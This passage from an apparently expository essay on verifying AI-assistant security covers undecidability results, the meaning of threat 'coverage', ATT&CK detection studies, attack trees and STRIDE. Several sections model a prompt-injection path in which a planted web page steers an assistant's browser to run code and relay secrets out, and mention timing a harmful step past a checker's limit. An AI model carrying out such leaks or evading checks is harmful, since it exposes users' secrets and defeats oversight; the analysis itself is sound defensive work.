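∀p ∀x ( payment(p) ∧ requestedBy(p, x) → ∃y ( approvedBy(p, y) ∧ ¬colleague(x, y) ) )

OWL 2 DL has no general way to write such triangles, because allowing them freely would make it undecidable. First-order logic allows them, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved independently in 1936 that no program can decide entailment for all first-order statements. Entailment is semi-decidable, because a program that lists all possible proofs in order will eventually reach a proof of any entailed statement. If the statement is not entailed, the search may never end.

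A short program can still check a finished list of payments, approvers and colleagues against the payment rule in seconds. The difficulty arises when the operator asks what follows from a set of axioms, because the reasoner then has to account for every situation in which the axioms are true.

### A faster logic for cloud security

In their first study of cloud security, Cauli and colleagues used a description logic that included "or", "not" and counting. Checking whether a knowledge base in that logic is consistent is NEXPTIME-complete, but actual running times were much better than this suggests. Inference took 2.1 seconds for a configuration with 132 resources, and they estimated that encoding it and running a hundred checks would take about 18 seconds in all. Inference took 16 seconds for the largest configuration, which had 508 resources. They considered this fast enough for real configurations,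 but later judged the logic too inefficient and wanted one that scaled to the size of cloud deployments. They also found that people without training in description logic struggled to write the queries.

Their replacement, the core-closed knowledge base, answers MUST and MAY queries in LOGSPACE in the size of the data, and the combined problem is NP-complete. It builds on DL-Lite, the family of logics behind the QL profile. For MUST queries, the speed comes from rewriting the query to include the axioms. In their example, every bucket is storage, and anything that stores its logs somewhere, or receives logs, is a bucket. The query "what is certainly storage?" therefore becomes "what is listed in the records as storage, a bucket, a sender of logs or a receiver of logs?" An ordinary database can answer that without further reasoning.

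Cauli and colleagues cite earlier results showing that fully closed predicates make some queries intractable in the size of the data, even in very weak description logics. Their design avoids this by closing predicates only for the resources that the file declares.

The lighter logic omits the axiom that data flows chain together, which had made it possible to find the route from the customer store to the developers' e-mail. An analyst can still query for routes of a fixed length, such as three links, but needs a separate query for each length. Cauli and colleagues left dataflow and permissions to future work. They expected permissions to require a logic in which new facts can cancel old conclusions.

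The axioms also cannot combine conditions with "and", so the assistant's coverage rule cannot be written as an axiom, although an analyst can run the same check as a query. A clean result from the faster tool therefore covers fewer kinds of weakness, and an operator who switches tools should check which earlier findings the new one can detect.

### Whether a permission can leak

One of the best-known undecidability results in computer security concerns permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, which may be a file or another subject. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object.

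Commands change the table. A command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed series of operations, with no loops. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. A typical command lets the owner of a file give another program the right to read it.

A command leaks a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it. The starting table is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Since an owner can always give a right away, the analyst first removes the trusted subjects from the table. For the assistant, the analyst might ask whether a helper program that the assistant creates could ever gain the right to read a file of secrets.

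Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system and every starting table. They did it by showing that a table of permissions can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite list of moves. The construction works like this:

1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order.
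2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
3. The machine's current state becomes another such right, which belongs to the subject at the machine's current position.
4. Each move becomes a command. Take the move "in state q, on reading X, write Y, step left and go to state p". The command checks that subject s owns subject s′ and that s′ has the rights q and X over itself. It then replaces X with Y at s′, deletes q there, and enters p at s.
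5. When the machine moves beyond the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

At most one command applies at any time, so the table simulates the machine one move at a time. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state. A program that could always predict leaks could therefore solve the halting problem. Harrison and colleagues add that the question is undecidable even for one fixed set of commands, built to simulate a machine that can run any program.

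Restrictions can make the question decidable. If each command performs only one operation, the problem is NP-complete, but the authors considered such systems unrealistic because a program could not even create a file and become its owner in one command. Without commands that create anything, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a specific system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder published the same year, in which security is decidable in time proportional to the system's size. The question remains undecidable if deletion is forbidden and rights can only accumulate, according to Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*.

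Tripunitara and Li point out in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* that the proof for one-operation commands ignored commands that delete rights, a mistake that several textbooks repeated. Deletions can matter because a right already in a cell can leak into that cell only after a command removes the right. Tripunitara and Li's corrected proof confirms that the problem is in NP, and the general undecidability result still holds.

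Unlimited creation also makes cloud systems hard to analyze. Cauli and colleagues considered whether some sequence of changes could bring a deployment into a state with a given property, such as a security weakness. This question is undecidable if the changes can introduce any number of new resources, but becomes decidable if the analyst fixes a finite set of resources in advance.

Every real computer has finite memory, so strictly speaking its leak question is decidable, though Harrison and colleagues note that this does not make it easy. They also caution that their theorem should not discourage anyone who verifies operating systems. They compare it with programming language grammars, where no algorithm can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, but a designer can write a particular grammar and prove that it is not.

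### Three ways of getting no answer

If the operator asks whether secrets can travel from the code runner to an outside address and the program reports no route, there are three different possible explanations. Summarizing any of them as "no threat found" would be misleading.

The reasoner may have finished and found that neither "there is a route" nor "there is no route" follows from the axioms. Perhaps nobody recorded whether the code runner can reach the network. Running the reasoner for longer won't help, because only a new fact can settle the question. If the report reads "no threat found", nobody will look for that fact, even though the connection may well be open.

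The reasoner may also have run out of time. In that case, a route may still follow from facts already in the knowledge base, and more time, a narrower question or a less expressive language might reveal it. Treating a timeout as a pass also creates a bad incentive, because the large, tangled configurations that most need review are the most likely to time out, and they would then pass without it.

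The remaining possibility is that no procedure can answer every question of this type. A program that looks for leaks by trying ever longer sequences of commands will eventually find any leak that exists, but if there is none, it may search forever. To the operator, this looks the same as a timeout, but no time limit would be long enough for every case.

Pérez-Acle gives an example of why a longer test may not help. A program goes through the even numbers, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Tests of between ten and a million steps all permitted the program. A proof of the conjecture would clear it, but no procedure can clear every safe program. An attacker who knows the time limit can use a simpler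 method and put the harmful step after the limit.

It is decidable whether the program breaks the rule within T steps, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about this must run for nearly T steps on some programs.

A good tool would report "not settled by the facts", "time limit reached" and "outside the class this tool can decide" as separate results. The operator can then look for the missing fact, allow more time, or change the system, for example by limiting how many helper programs the assistant may create.

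### Does undecidability mean that AI safety cannot be verified?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) draws a much broader conclusion from these theorems in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, arguing that no AI can be both truly general and persistently certifiable as safe by an algorithm. The argument starts from Rice's theorem. If a property concerns what programs compute, and some programs have it while others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Safe behaviour is such a property, so no algorithm can correctly sort all AI systems into safe and unsafe.

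That is right, but only for a verifier that has to handle every possible program. Some particular programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints "no" and stops, which is easily proved harmless. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements, including some true ones. A sound verifier may therefore fail to prove that some safe system is safe, but this incompleteness would not lead it to approve an unsafe one.

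Real machines are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take far too much computation. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a general AI would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can tell in general whether the next version will still be safe. However, a system could be built to adopt only changes that come with a proof of safety. It would reject some harmless improvements because nobody had found a proof, but the undecidability of the general question would not let an unsafe change through. Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code, which works this way, as a sacrifice of generality. The disagreement is then about how much useful ability such a system would lose, which undecidability theorems do not measure.

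Pérez-Acle's more cautious treatment considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and enforces one of three rules: never perform a forbidden action, never let the published output depend on a secret, or always answer eventually. For the first rule, the gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program, but no method can confirm every case of compliance. For the other two, no method can confirm every violation or every case of compliance. Pérez-Acle nonetheless rejects the conclusion that gatekeeping is hopeless, because a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, not a way to classify every program.

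In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the theoretical obstacle proved to concern specially constructed programs more than typical ones. Attackers can choose such programs deliberately, so a gatekeeper that admits whatever it fails to refute would still be vulnerable. A gatekeeper that rejects every program without a proof would block these attacks, but it would also reject compliant programs that lack a proof, and those need not be very long. Pérez-Acle shows that any sound rulebook of n bits leaves out some compliant program of about n bits.

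The best reply to the argument from undecidability is therefore that engineers can design software whose safety is feasible to prove, just as language designers choose grammars that they can prove unambiguous. They do not have to verify arbitrary software. An operator can make the leak question decidable by fixing the number of helper programs, and can also make it quick to answer by choosing a simple enough permission scheme.

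The reply works best for parts that people write, such as permission systems and sandboxes. It is weaker for the neural network inside an assistant, which is produced by training rather than written with a proof in mind. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines a simplified form of the problem, which is whether any input makes a transformer encoder, a type of network used to process language, give a particular result. In general this is undecidable. With fixed-width numbers, as on real hardware, it is decidable and in NEXPTIME for a broad class of these encoders, but solving it could still take too long for a large network.

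### An argument from Kolmogorov complexity

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, April 2026) claims a limit on verification that does not depend on computing power. The argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information a string contains. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits can print them.

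Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy that applies as a single string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The paper's conclusion is that no fixed, sound verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. The theorem behind it is narrower. For large enough n, the verifier cannot prove any statement of the form

P(x) ∧ K(x) > n

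The proof is by contradiction. If the verifier could prove, for arbitrarily large n, that some specific x has complexity greater than n, a short program could search through its proofs, find one, and print that x. The program needs only a fixed amount of code plus about log n bits to write down n. So x would have a complexity of roughly log n at most, although the verifier had proved that its complexity was greater than n.

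The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about certification does not follow. The verifier cannot prove that x has high complexity, but Gregory Chaitin had already shown this in 1974, and this result does not depend on the policy. To certify an output, a verifier only has to prove P(x), meaning that x complies with the policy. The claimed limit does not exist, for example, for the policy that an output must begin with a zero. About half of all binary outputs comply, including some of enormous complexity, and a verifier can prove that each one complies by checking its first digit.

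Hasan's proposed remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each output, has a related problem. If a compliant output had no proof that a fixed verifier could accept, there would be no proof to attach.

### Cheaper proofs

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of research-level theorems. This strengthens the case for designing systems to be verifiable, since one of the main objections has been that proofs take too much expert labour. Fewer questions should also go unanswered because a search ran out of time. Undecidability remains because an AI prover is itself a program, so the argument about D and G applies to it too. A better prover also cannot make up for missing records. If nobody has recorded whether the code runner can reach the network, the prover cannot derive whether secrets can get out that way.

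## What it means to infer that every threat is covered

Every conclusion about the assistant's coverage relies on facts of the form counters(d, t). People who enter these facts may mean different things by "counters", so an operator who reads "every threat is covered" needs to know which meaning they intended.

### Three meanings of "covers"

A threat such as t1 is a type of attack, and each actual attempt is an instance of it. One attacker might put instructions in the text of a message, and another might put them in an attachment. Write instance(i, t) for "i is an attack of type t" and stops(d, i) for "defence d stops attack i". A statement that d covers t may then express any of these relations:

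- **Relevant:** someone has judged that d has something to do with t.
- **Stops some:** d stops at least one instance of t, or ∃i ( instance(i, t) ∧ stops(d, i) ).
- **Stops all:** d stops every instance of t, or ∀i ( instance(i, t) → stops(d, i) ).

The table shows what follows if a program reports that every catalogued threat is covered.

| Meaning of "covers" | What the report supports | Evidence needed for each fact |
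|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Someone has linked each threat to an installed defence | A reviewer's judgement |
| Stops some | For each threat, at least one possible attack would fail | One successful test |
| Stops all | No attack of a catalogued type succeeds | An argument about every possible attack of that type |

Most operators probably want the conclusion in the last row, but tests alone seldom justify it. A mail filter that blocks a thousand planted instructions in testing has stopped some instances of t1, but it may still let the next one through.

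A reasoner cannot repair a weak relation. The coverage rule has the same form whichever relation "counters" expresses, so the program derives covered(t1) in every case. Adding more weak facts doesn't help either. Suppose the operator installs two mail filters, and each stops some instances of t1. The two filters might between them stop every attack, but they might also stop the same few attacks and let all the others through. Both situations fit the facts, so the facts do not entail that the filters together stop everything. The missing axiom is

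∀i ( instance(i, t1) → stops(filter1, i) ∨ stops(filter2, i) )

This is a claim about every possible attack through mail, and somebody has to find evidence for it.

Published mappings between defences and threats often don't specify how far a defence counters a threat. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, used a mapping between security controls from the US standards agency NIST and the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour. They point out that the mapping does not indicate whether a control mitigates a technique fully or partially, or whether it is enough by itself. They therefore counted a control as mitigating a technique if it helped, even partially, to detect the technique, protect against it or recover from the damage, so a control that only helps with detection or recovery still counts.

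Recording degrees of coverage is one improvement. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which assesses how well datasets for network intrusion detection cover attack techniques, uses the labels "full", "partial", "none" and "unknown". Two language models, Claude and Gemini, answer five yes-or-no questions about each dataset and technique, and if their labels differ, the paper uses the more cautious one. This prevents some overstatement, but not when both models make the same mistake. A reasoner could carry such labels through a derivation and report t1 as partially covered, but the result would still depend on whoever assigned the labels.

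### How the percentage depends on the catalogue

The assistant has a recorded defence against two of its three threats, so its coverage is 67 percent. Suppose the operator splits t2 into instructions in a page's visible text and instructions in text that human readers cannot see. Neither has a recorded defence, so coverage falls to two of four, or 50 percent, although the assistant has not changed.

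Other changes to the catalogue raise the figure. If the operator instead splits t3 into three kinds of leak and records the sandbox against each, coverage rises to four of five, or 80 percent. Merging t1 and t2 into a single threat called "planted instructions" raises coverage to two of two if "covers" means "stops some", because the mail filter stops some planted instructions.

In general, if k of n threats are covered, splitting an uncovered threat into m uncovered parts gives a share of

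k / (n + m − 1)

and splitting a covered threat into m covered parts gives

(k + m − 1) / (n + m − 1)

The score approaches 100 percent as m grows, so a vendor can get a high score by subdividing the threats that its product already handles.

The statement "no catalogued threat is uncovered" holds up better than a percentage when a threat is split into subtypes, but only if "covers" means "stops all". A defence that stops every attack of some type also stops every attack of each subtype, so splitting the threat reveals no gap. If the defence stops only some of the attacks, splitting can reveal a gap. For example, the assistant's mail filter ignores attachments, so once the operator divides t1 into message text and attachments, the catalogue has an entry that nothing covers. Splitting a threat is therefore a useful way to test a record marked "covered".

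Published figures also depend on counting choices. *A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) collects the attack rules that researchers had written for MulVAL since 2005. The rules could express 42 of 205 ATT&CK techniques, or 20 percent. The total of 205 counts a technique once for each attacker goal it serves. Twenty-three techniques serve more than one goal, so only 177 are distinct. Weighting each technique by the number of attacker groups recorded as using it raises the coverage to 34 percent.

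Tayouri and colleagues count a technique as expressed if the rules can represent at least one way of carrying it out. They consider covering every way unrealistic, because nobody can know them all.

### Coverage in commercial security products

Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, measured coverage of the ATT&CK catalogue in endpoint detection products that companies use. In a 2020 survey they cite, 57 percent of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge how well their products worked. A company that assesses cyber risk told them its customers often took 90 percent coverage to mean "90 percent secure".

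The products search computers' activity logs for signs of an attack. Each has a set of detection rules, whose authors label them with the ATT&CK techniques they are meant to detect. Virkud and colleagues counted a technique as covered if at least one rule had its label. This is a weak relation, since the rule may detect only one version of the technique, and an alert does not by itself stop an attack.

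They compared three commercial rulesets from October 2022 with the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK:

| Product | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk scores |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column leaves out rules that the vendors' developers scored as low or medium risk. Analysts are less likely to investigate alerts from these rules, so about half of Splunk's and Elastic's coverage may be of little use. Carbon Black scores its rules by severity instead, and its high-severity rules alone cover 46 percent. The count also doesn't measure how thoroughly a product covers each technique. Between 10 and 13 percent of techniques had only one rule, while Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique.

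Fifty-three techniques had no rule in any of the three products, so a company that bought all three would still lack rules for 28 percent of the catalogue. Three researchers read ATT&CK's descriptions of these techniques to work out why, sometimes assigning several reasons to one technique. The known detection methods work poorly for 21 techniques, and MITRE acknowledges this for 14 of them. Thirteen target systems other than the computers that the products monitor, and eight take place on other people's platforms, such as an attacker reading a company's social media pages. Nine depend on the particular software that a customer runs, and nine have a suggested detection method that is too vague to turn into a rule. The researchers found no reason why two of the techniques lacked rules.

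These interpretations come from the researchers, not the vendors, but they suggest that most of the gaps are not oversights. A vendor aiming for 100 percent would have to write many rules that produce false alarms, which could make the product worse despite its higher score.

Virkud and colleagues also checked whether vendors label the same threat in the same way. They found 37 threats, such as malicious programs, software flaws and attacker groups, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of the 37, no two products shared a technique label, and the products agreed completely on only one threat. Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because an attacker group does many things and each vendor may have written rules for different ones. But labels also differed where the rules were nearly identical. Elastic and Splunk both had a rule for suspicious uses of nslookup, a program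 that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule as detecting an attacker who controls a machine remotely, and Splunk labelled its rule as detecting data theft.

A knowledge base built from these labels would therefore credit the two products with different coverage for almost the same rule. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that varied labels might even be good. That is plausible if analysts use the labels to explain an alert, but the variation makes the labels less suitable for counting. In its guidance, MITRE advises against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and against assuming that detecting one way of performing a technique is enough.

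Later work on Sigma, a public collection of volunteer-written detection rules, shows how coverage can shrink while the label stays the same. Virkud and colleagues had found that Sigma covered 151 techniques, or 79 percent. Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, counted 329 in a copy from April 2026, but they seem to have counted subtypes separately, so the two figures do not show a trend. Of the 329, 84 had only one rule each.

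When a rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion that makes the rule ignore a certain program or account. Over nine years, Sigma's maintainers added exclusions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in 304. In one case, a maintainer excluded a standard Windows program from a rule that detects programs reading the memory where Windows keeps passwords. The exclusion may have been sensible, but the rule now misses an attack through that program, and its label hasn't changed. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) also found continuing trade-offs in such rules rather than steady convergence.

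The same could happen to the assistant. If the mail filter keeps blocking messages between colleagues, an engineer might exempt the company's own addresses. An attacker who hijacks a colleague's account could then get instructions past the filter. The fact counters(filter, t1) is still true if "counters" means "stops some", so nobody has a reason to change it.

### Attacks that combine several steps

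A catalogue lists threats one at a time, but attackers can combine them. Three threats allow four combinations of two or more, and twenty allow more than a million, so listing every combination soon becomes impractical. Security engineers usually describe individual attack steps instead and have a program work out how attackers could combine them.

An attack tree, which Bruce Schneier introduced in 1999, breaks an attacker's goal down into smaller steps. The attacker needs only one branch of an OR node but every branch of an AND node. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, give the example of an attacker who wants someone's PIN. The attacker can steal the notebook that contains it or intercept transactions that use weak encryption. The second route is an AND node because it requires both the interception and the weak encryption.

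For the assistant, suppose that the code runner has access to secrets. The sandbox blocks its network connection, so the operator recorded the sandbox against t3. But the code runner also returns its output to the assistant, and the browser can send that output to an attacker as part of a web address. The tree has this form:

secrets get out = network ∨ (page ∧ relay)

Here "network" means the code sends the secrets out over its own connection, "page" means a planted web page takes control of what the assistant does, and "relay" means the code runner's output reaches the browser.

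A minimal attack is a set of steps that achieves the goal but would fail if any one were missing. This tree has two, {network} and {page, relay}. A set of defences blocks every attack in the tree exactly when it removes at least one step from each minimal attack. The sandbox removes "network". To block the other attack, the operator could find a page filter that stops every planted page or, more simply, prevent the browser from receiving the code runner's output. A coverage query would not return the simpler fix, because passing output between tools is a normal function and has no entry in the threat catalogue.

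Suppose the operator instead installs a page filter that stops most planted pages, and records it against t2. All three catalogued threats are now marked "covered", but a page that gets past the filter can still extract the secrets. If t3 includes every leak that involves code, this attack is an instance of t3, and the sandbox never stopped all of t3. If t3 includes only leaks over the code runner's own connection, the combined attack is missing from the catalogue.

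Covering each threat separately would be enough if every attack needed at least one catalogued step, and each defence stopped its step regardless of what the attacker had already achieved. Tests of single defences rarely establish the second condition. For example, people who test the sandbox by itself usually do so while no attacker controls the browser.

Attack trees also depend on the analyst's choices, including how finely to divide the steps. Oliveira and colleagues found that published trees mix actions, events and objects. One tree has a step called just "Database", with no indication of what the attacker does to it. They expect that two people working separately on the same scenario would draw completely different trees, though they did not test this.

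### Attack graphs and the attacker who never loses ground

With MulVAL, nobody has to draw a tree by hand. The tool produces an attack graph, which links facts about the system to attack steps, and those steps to whatever the attacker gains. The assistant's weakness can be written in the same style:

```
attackerWrites(page)             reads(browser, page)
sendsCode(browser, codeRunner)   returnsOutput(codeRunner, browser)
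holds(codeRunner, secrets)       online(browser)

steers(attacker, T)   ← attackerWrites(P), reads(T, P)
runsCode(attacker, U) ← steers(attacker, T), sendsCode(T, U)
leaks(S)              ← runsCode(attacker, U), holds(U, S),
                        returnsOutput(U, T), steers(attacker, T),
                        online(T)
```

The engine finds a two-step path from the browser to the code runner:

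1. The attacker wrote a page that the browser reads, so the engine derives steers(attacker, browser).
2. The browser can pass code to the code runner, so the engine derives runsCode(attacker, codeRunner).

In a third round, the reasoner derives leaks(secrets) because the output returns to an online browser that the attacker steers. The code runner has no "online" fact because it is sandboxed.

This model represents a defence by leaving out a fact. If the operator stops the code runner from returning output to the browser, the model drops returnsOutput(codeRunner, browser) and the attack graph no longer shows a leak, although the attacker can still run code inside the sandbox. A page filter that stops only some planted pages doesn't change the result, because the browser still reads a page that the attacker wrote. The coverage query can therefore mark all three threats as covered while the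 attack graph shows a leak. These results are consistent because the query and the graph use different facts.

The leak rule requires the attacker to be steering the browser when the output comes back. Once the engine has derived that the attacker is steering the browser, it treats this as still true, because Datalog never withdraws a derived fact. This is the monotonicity assumption, which Tayouri and colleagues trace to a 2002 paper by Ammann and others. Ou and colleagues explain it as meaning that gaining one privilege never makes further attacks harder, so an attacker keeps everything gained so far. The assumption saves a great deal of computation because the number of facts that MulVAL can derive grows only polynomially with the size of the network, whereas the number of possible network states grows exponentially.

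Real attackers do lose access. If the assistant starts a fresh browser session after every code run, the planted instructions may be gone before the output arrives. The leak then fails, but the engine still reports it. This error is cautious when the question is whether an attack is possible, because the attacker in the model can do at least as much as the real one, provided the rules describe every step the real attacker can take.

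*Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* states in its abstract that methods which assume attackers never lose access cannot represent real-world situations. This limitation is serious for defences that work by removing an intruder. Companies buy detection products like Splunk's so that their staff can notice an attacker and cut off access, but such products make no difference in a model with this assumption.

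In *ATAG* (2025), Gandhi and colleagues extended MulVAL to applications made up of several AI agents. In tests on two such applications, they generated attack paths that combined planted instructions, excessive permissions, and one agent's careless handling of another's output. A tool like this can find a path that nobody had listed, but a single missing rule can remove the whole path from the graph. This makes the figure of 42 techniques out of 205 more worrying than it first appears, because a path through five techniques needs rules for all five.

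### What coverage queries do well

Coverage queries are better at finding gaps than at ruling them out. Suppose the operator's list of defences that might be relevant to t2 is empty. If the list is complete, no installed defence stops any instance of t2. A relation as weak as "might be relevant to" can therefore support a strong negative conclusion.

Rahman and Williams used their mapping in this way and found that 53 of the 188 ATT&CK techniques they examined had no matching control among NIST's 298. (The match with the 53 techniques that lacked detection rules is a coincidence, since the two studies compared different things.) Most of the techniques without a matching control help an attacker get around defences or gather information about the target. An organisation that had adopted every control on the list would still want to look for other protection against them.

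In the same data, only 101 of the 298 controls matched any technique, and a group of 20 together matched 134 of the 135 techniques that had a control. Rahman and Williams recommend that organisations with no controls start with those 20. This is sensible advice, though some of the matches may represent only partial protection.

A similar query finds threats that depend on a single defence:

```
hasBackup(D, T)   ← installed(D), installed(E), counters(E, T), D ≠ E
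soleDefence(D, T) ← threat(T), installed(D), counters(D, T),
                    not hasBackup(D, T)
```

For the assistant, it returns the mail filter for t1 and the sandbox for t3. While the sandbox is turned off, t3 has no recorded defence. In a larger system, the operator can use the results to count how many threats each defence is listed against. A filter that is the only defence against ten threats should get more testing than one with a backup, and nobody should switch it off without checking what depends on it.

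## Whether a list of threats can be known to be exhaustive

Coverage queries search only the threat catalogue. An operator who wants a conclusion about every real threat has to add a claim about the catalogue itself, which gives this argument:

1. Every listed threat is covered.
2. Every real threat is on the list.
3. Therefore, every real threat is covered.

In the earlier rules, threat(t) meant an entry in the catalogue. Here it helps to have two predicates: listed(t) for an entry in the catalogue, and threat(t) for a real threat, whether or not anyone has recorded it. The argument then becomes:

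- ∀t ( listed(t) → covered(t) )
- ∀t ( threat(t) → listed(t) )
- therefore ∀t ( threat(t) → covered(t) )

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. The first premise follows from the records if they are true. The second is the exhaustiveness axiom, which somebody has to assert because the entries do not imply it.

### A premise about the world

The second premise is about attackers, their tools and everything the assistant is connected to. A single discovery can refute it, as the attack through a data file did. Confirming it is much harder. If a long search finds nothing new, the list may be exhaustive, or the searchers may have kept looking in the same places. A list can therefore be exhaustive without anyone being able to know it.

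The premise is easier to support when it concerns something that people built. Suppose the operator considers only planted instructions, and reasons that these can reach the assistant only through a channel that carries text into it. An engineer looks for such channels in the code and network settings and finds three: mail, web pages and the files that the code runner opens. If there are no others, every planted instruction arrives through one of these. This argument rests on evidence that others can check, but the engineer might have overlooked a channel, such as error messages from a web server. The argument also doesn't cover other types of threat, such as an employee who copies the secrets by hand.

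### Making the list exhaustive by definition

The operator might try to avoid the problem by adding a catch-all entry, "any other threat", defined as any real threat that is not t1, t2 or t3:

other(t) ↔ threat(t) ∧ t ≠ t1 ∧ t ≠ t2 ∧ t ≠ t3

Every real threat is now, by definition, t1, t2, t3 or a member of the catch-all class. The operator therefore needed no evidence about attackers to make the list exhaustive.

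The difficulty has moved to the first premise, which now requires a defence against the catch-all class. If "counters" means "stops all", no test could establish that a defence stops every attack nobody has thought of. If it means "stops some", one success against a new attack would be enough to mark the class as covered, and the operator would learn almost nothing about the other attacks in it. If it means only "relevant", somebody could link the class to the incident response team, and the program would report full coverage. The sensible course is to leave the catch-all entry permanently uncovered, as a reminder that the catalogue may have gaps.

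Some protections work against unlisted attacks because they remove what the attacker wants. If the assistant never has access to any secrets, no attack on it can leak them. That rules out one type of harm without a list of attacks, but an attacker might still get the assistant to delete files or send fraudulent mail.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a large collection of AI risks, contains a catch-all class of this type. It sorts risks by whether the cause is a human, an AI system or "other", which covers risks that arise from the interaction of people and AI as well as those whose cause is unclear. In the March 2026 version, "other" holds 21 percent of the sorted risks. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the human-caused risks through training requirements and the AI-caused ones through technical standards, but neither remedy is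 aimed at the risks classed as "other".

### How many threats analysts find

Even if nobody can prove that a list of threats is exhaustive, an operator might trust it because competent people drew it up with a good method. Researchers have measured how well this works for STRIDE, a Microsoft method whose name stands for six categories of threat: spoofing (posing as another user or program), tampering, repudiation (denying one's own actions), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst draws a diagram of the system, decides which categories apply to each element, and then works through checklists of specific threats, arranged as trees.

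Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft’s threat modeling technique*, had 57 master's students apply STRIDE to a newspaper publisher's online system, in teams of about four. The researchers decided which threats in the trees applied to the system and then checked each team's report for correct threats (TP), incorrect ones (FP) and overlooked ones (FN). From these they calculated two scores:

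- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported threats that are correct
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of applicable threats that the team reported

In the first two years of the study, with 41 students in ten teams, precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36. The average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. In the third year, 16 students analysed a version of the system that already had some security controls. Their precision was 0.76 and recall 0.31.

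One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer on the task did not find more. The students rated the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers concluded that the students did not realise how much they had missed. An outsider would also have trouble noticing the omissions. One team's report would have looked careful because it contained 13 correct threats and only 4 incorrect ones, but the team had missed 48.

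Professionals may do better than students, and the study covered only one system. But the students had three lectures totalling seven and a half hours, and Scandariato and colleagues cite a Microsoft report that most practitioners there have at most two hours of training in threat modelling.

The study scored teams against STRIDE's own set of trees, which matters more for the second premise than the students' inexperience does. A reported threat counted as correct only if it matched an entry in the trees. The researchers' criteria would have classed a real threat outside the trees as an error if a team reported it, and the scores would not have changed if every team missed it. Perfect recall would therefore have shown only that a team had found every threat in the trees, not every threat that existed.

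A program can eliminate the omissions that this study measured by applying every entry in the trees to every element of a diagram, but the resulting list is long. Scandariato and colleagues calculated that a full listing would contain 214 threats for the average team's diagram. An early Microsoft tool took roughly this approach, and its users had to prune the output by hand.

A later experiment compared a version of STRIDE that goes through the diagram element by element with one that goes through the interactions between elements. The versions differed significantly in recall, but not in precision or productivity (correct threats found per hour). In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students and also found no significant difference in precision or productivity, though they could not show that the versions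 were equally good. They did not measure recall, so the replication leaves open whether the choice of version affects how much analysts overlook.

### Threats that analysts rule out

Analysts also leave threats out deliberately, often because of an assumption about the system. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, collected 96 threat models of the same system, a service that produces and delivers documents such as invoices and payslips. Students wrote 91 of them and experts wrote five. Together they contained 682 threats and 640 written assumptions, or almost one assumption for each threat. The researchers classified each assumption by its effect on the list:

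| Effect of the assumption | Students (602 assumptions) | Experts (38 assumptions) |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes threats | 58% | 74% |
| Explains why a threat is included | 24% | 18% |
| Sets a threat's priority | 16% | 3% |
| Unclear | 2% | 5% |

There were too few experts for a firm comparison, but they show no sign of relying less on exclusion than the students did. One assumption was that encryption keys are stored safely, which excludes every threat that involves a stolen key. Another, which seems optimistic, was that all employees have passwords nobody can guess because they have had password training.

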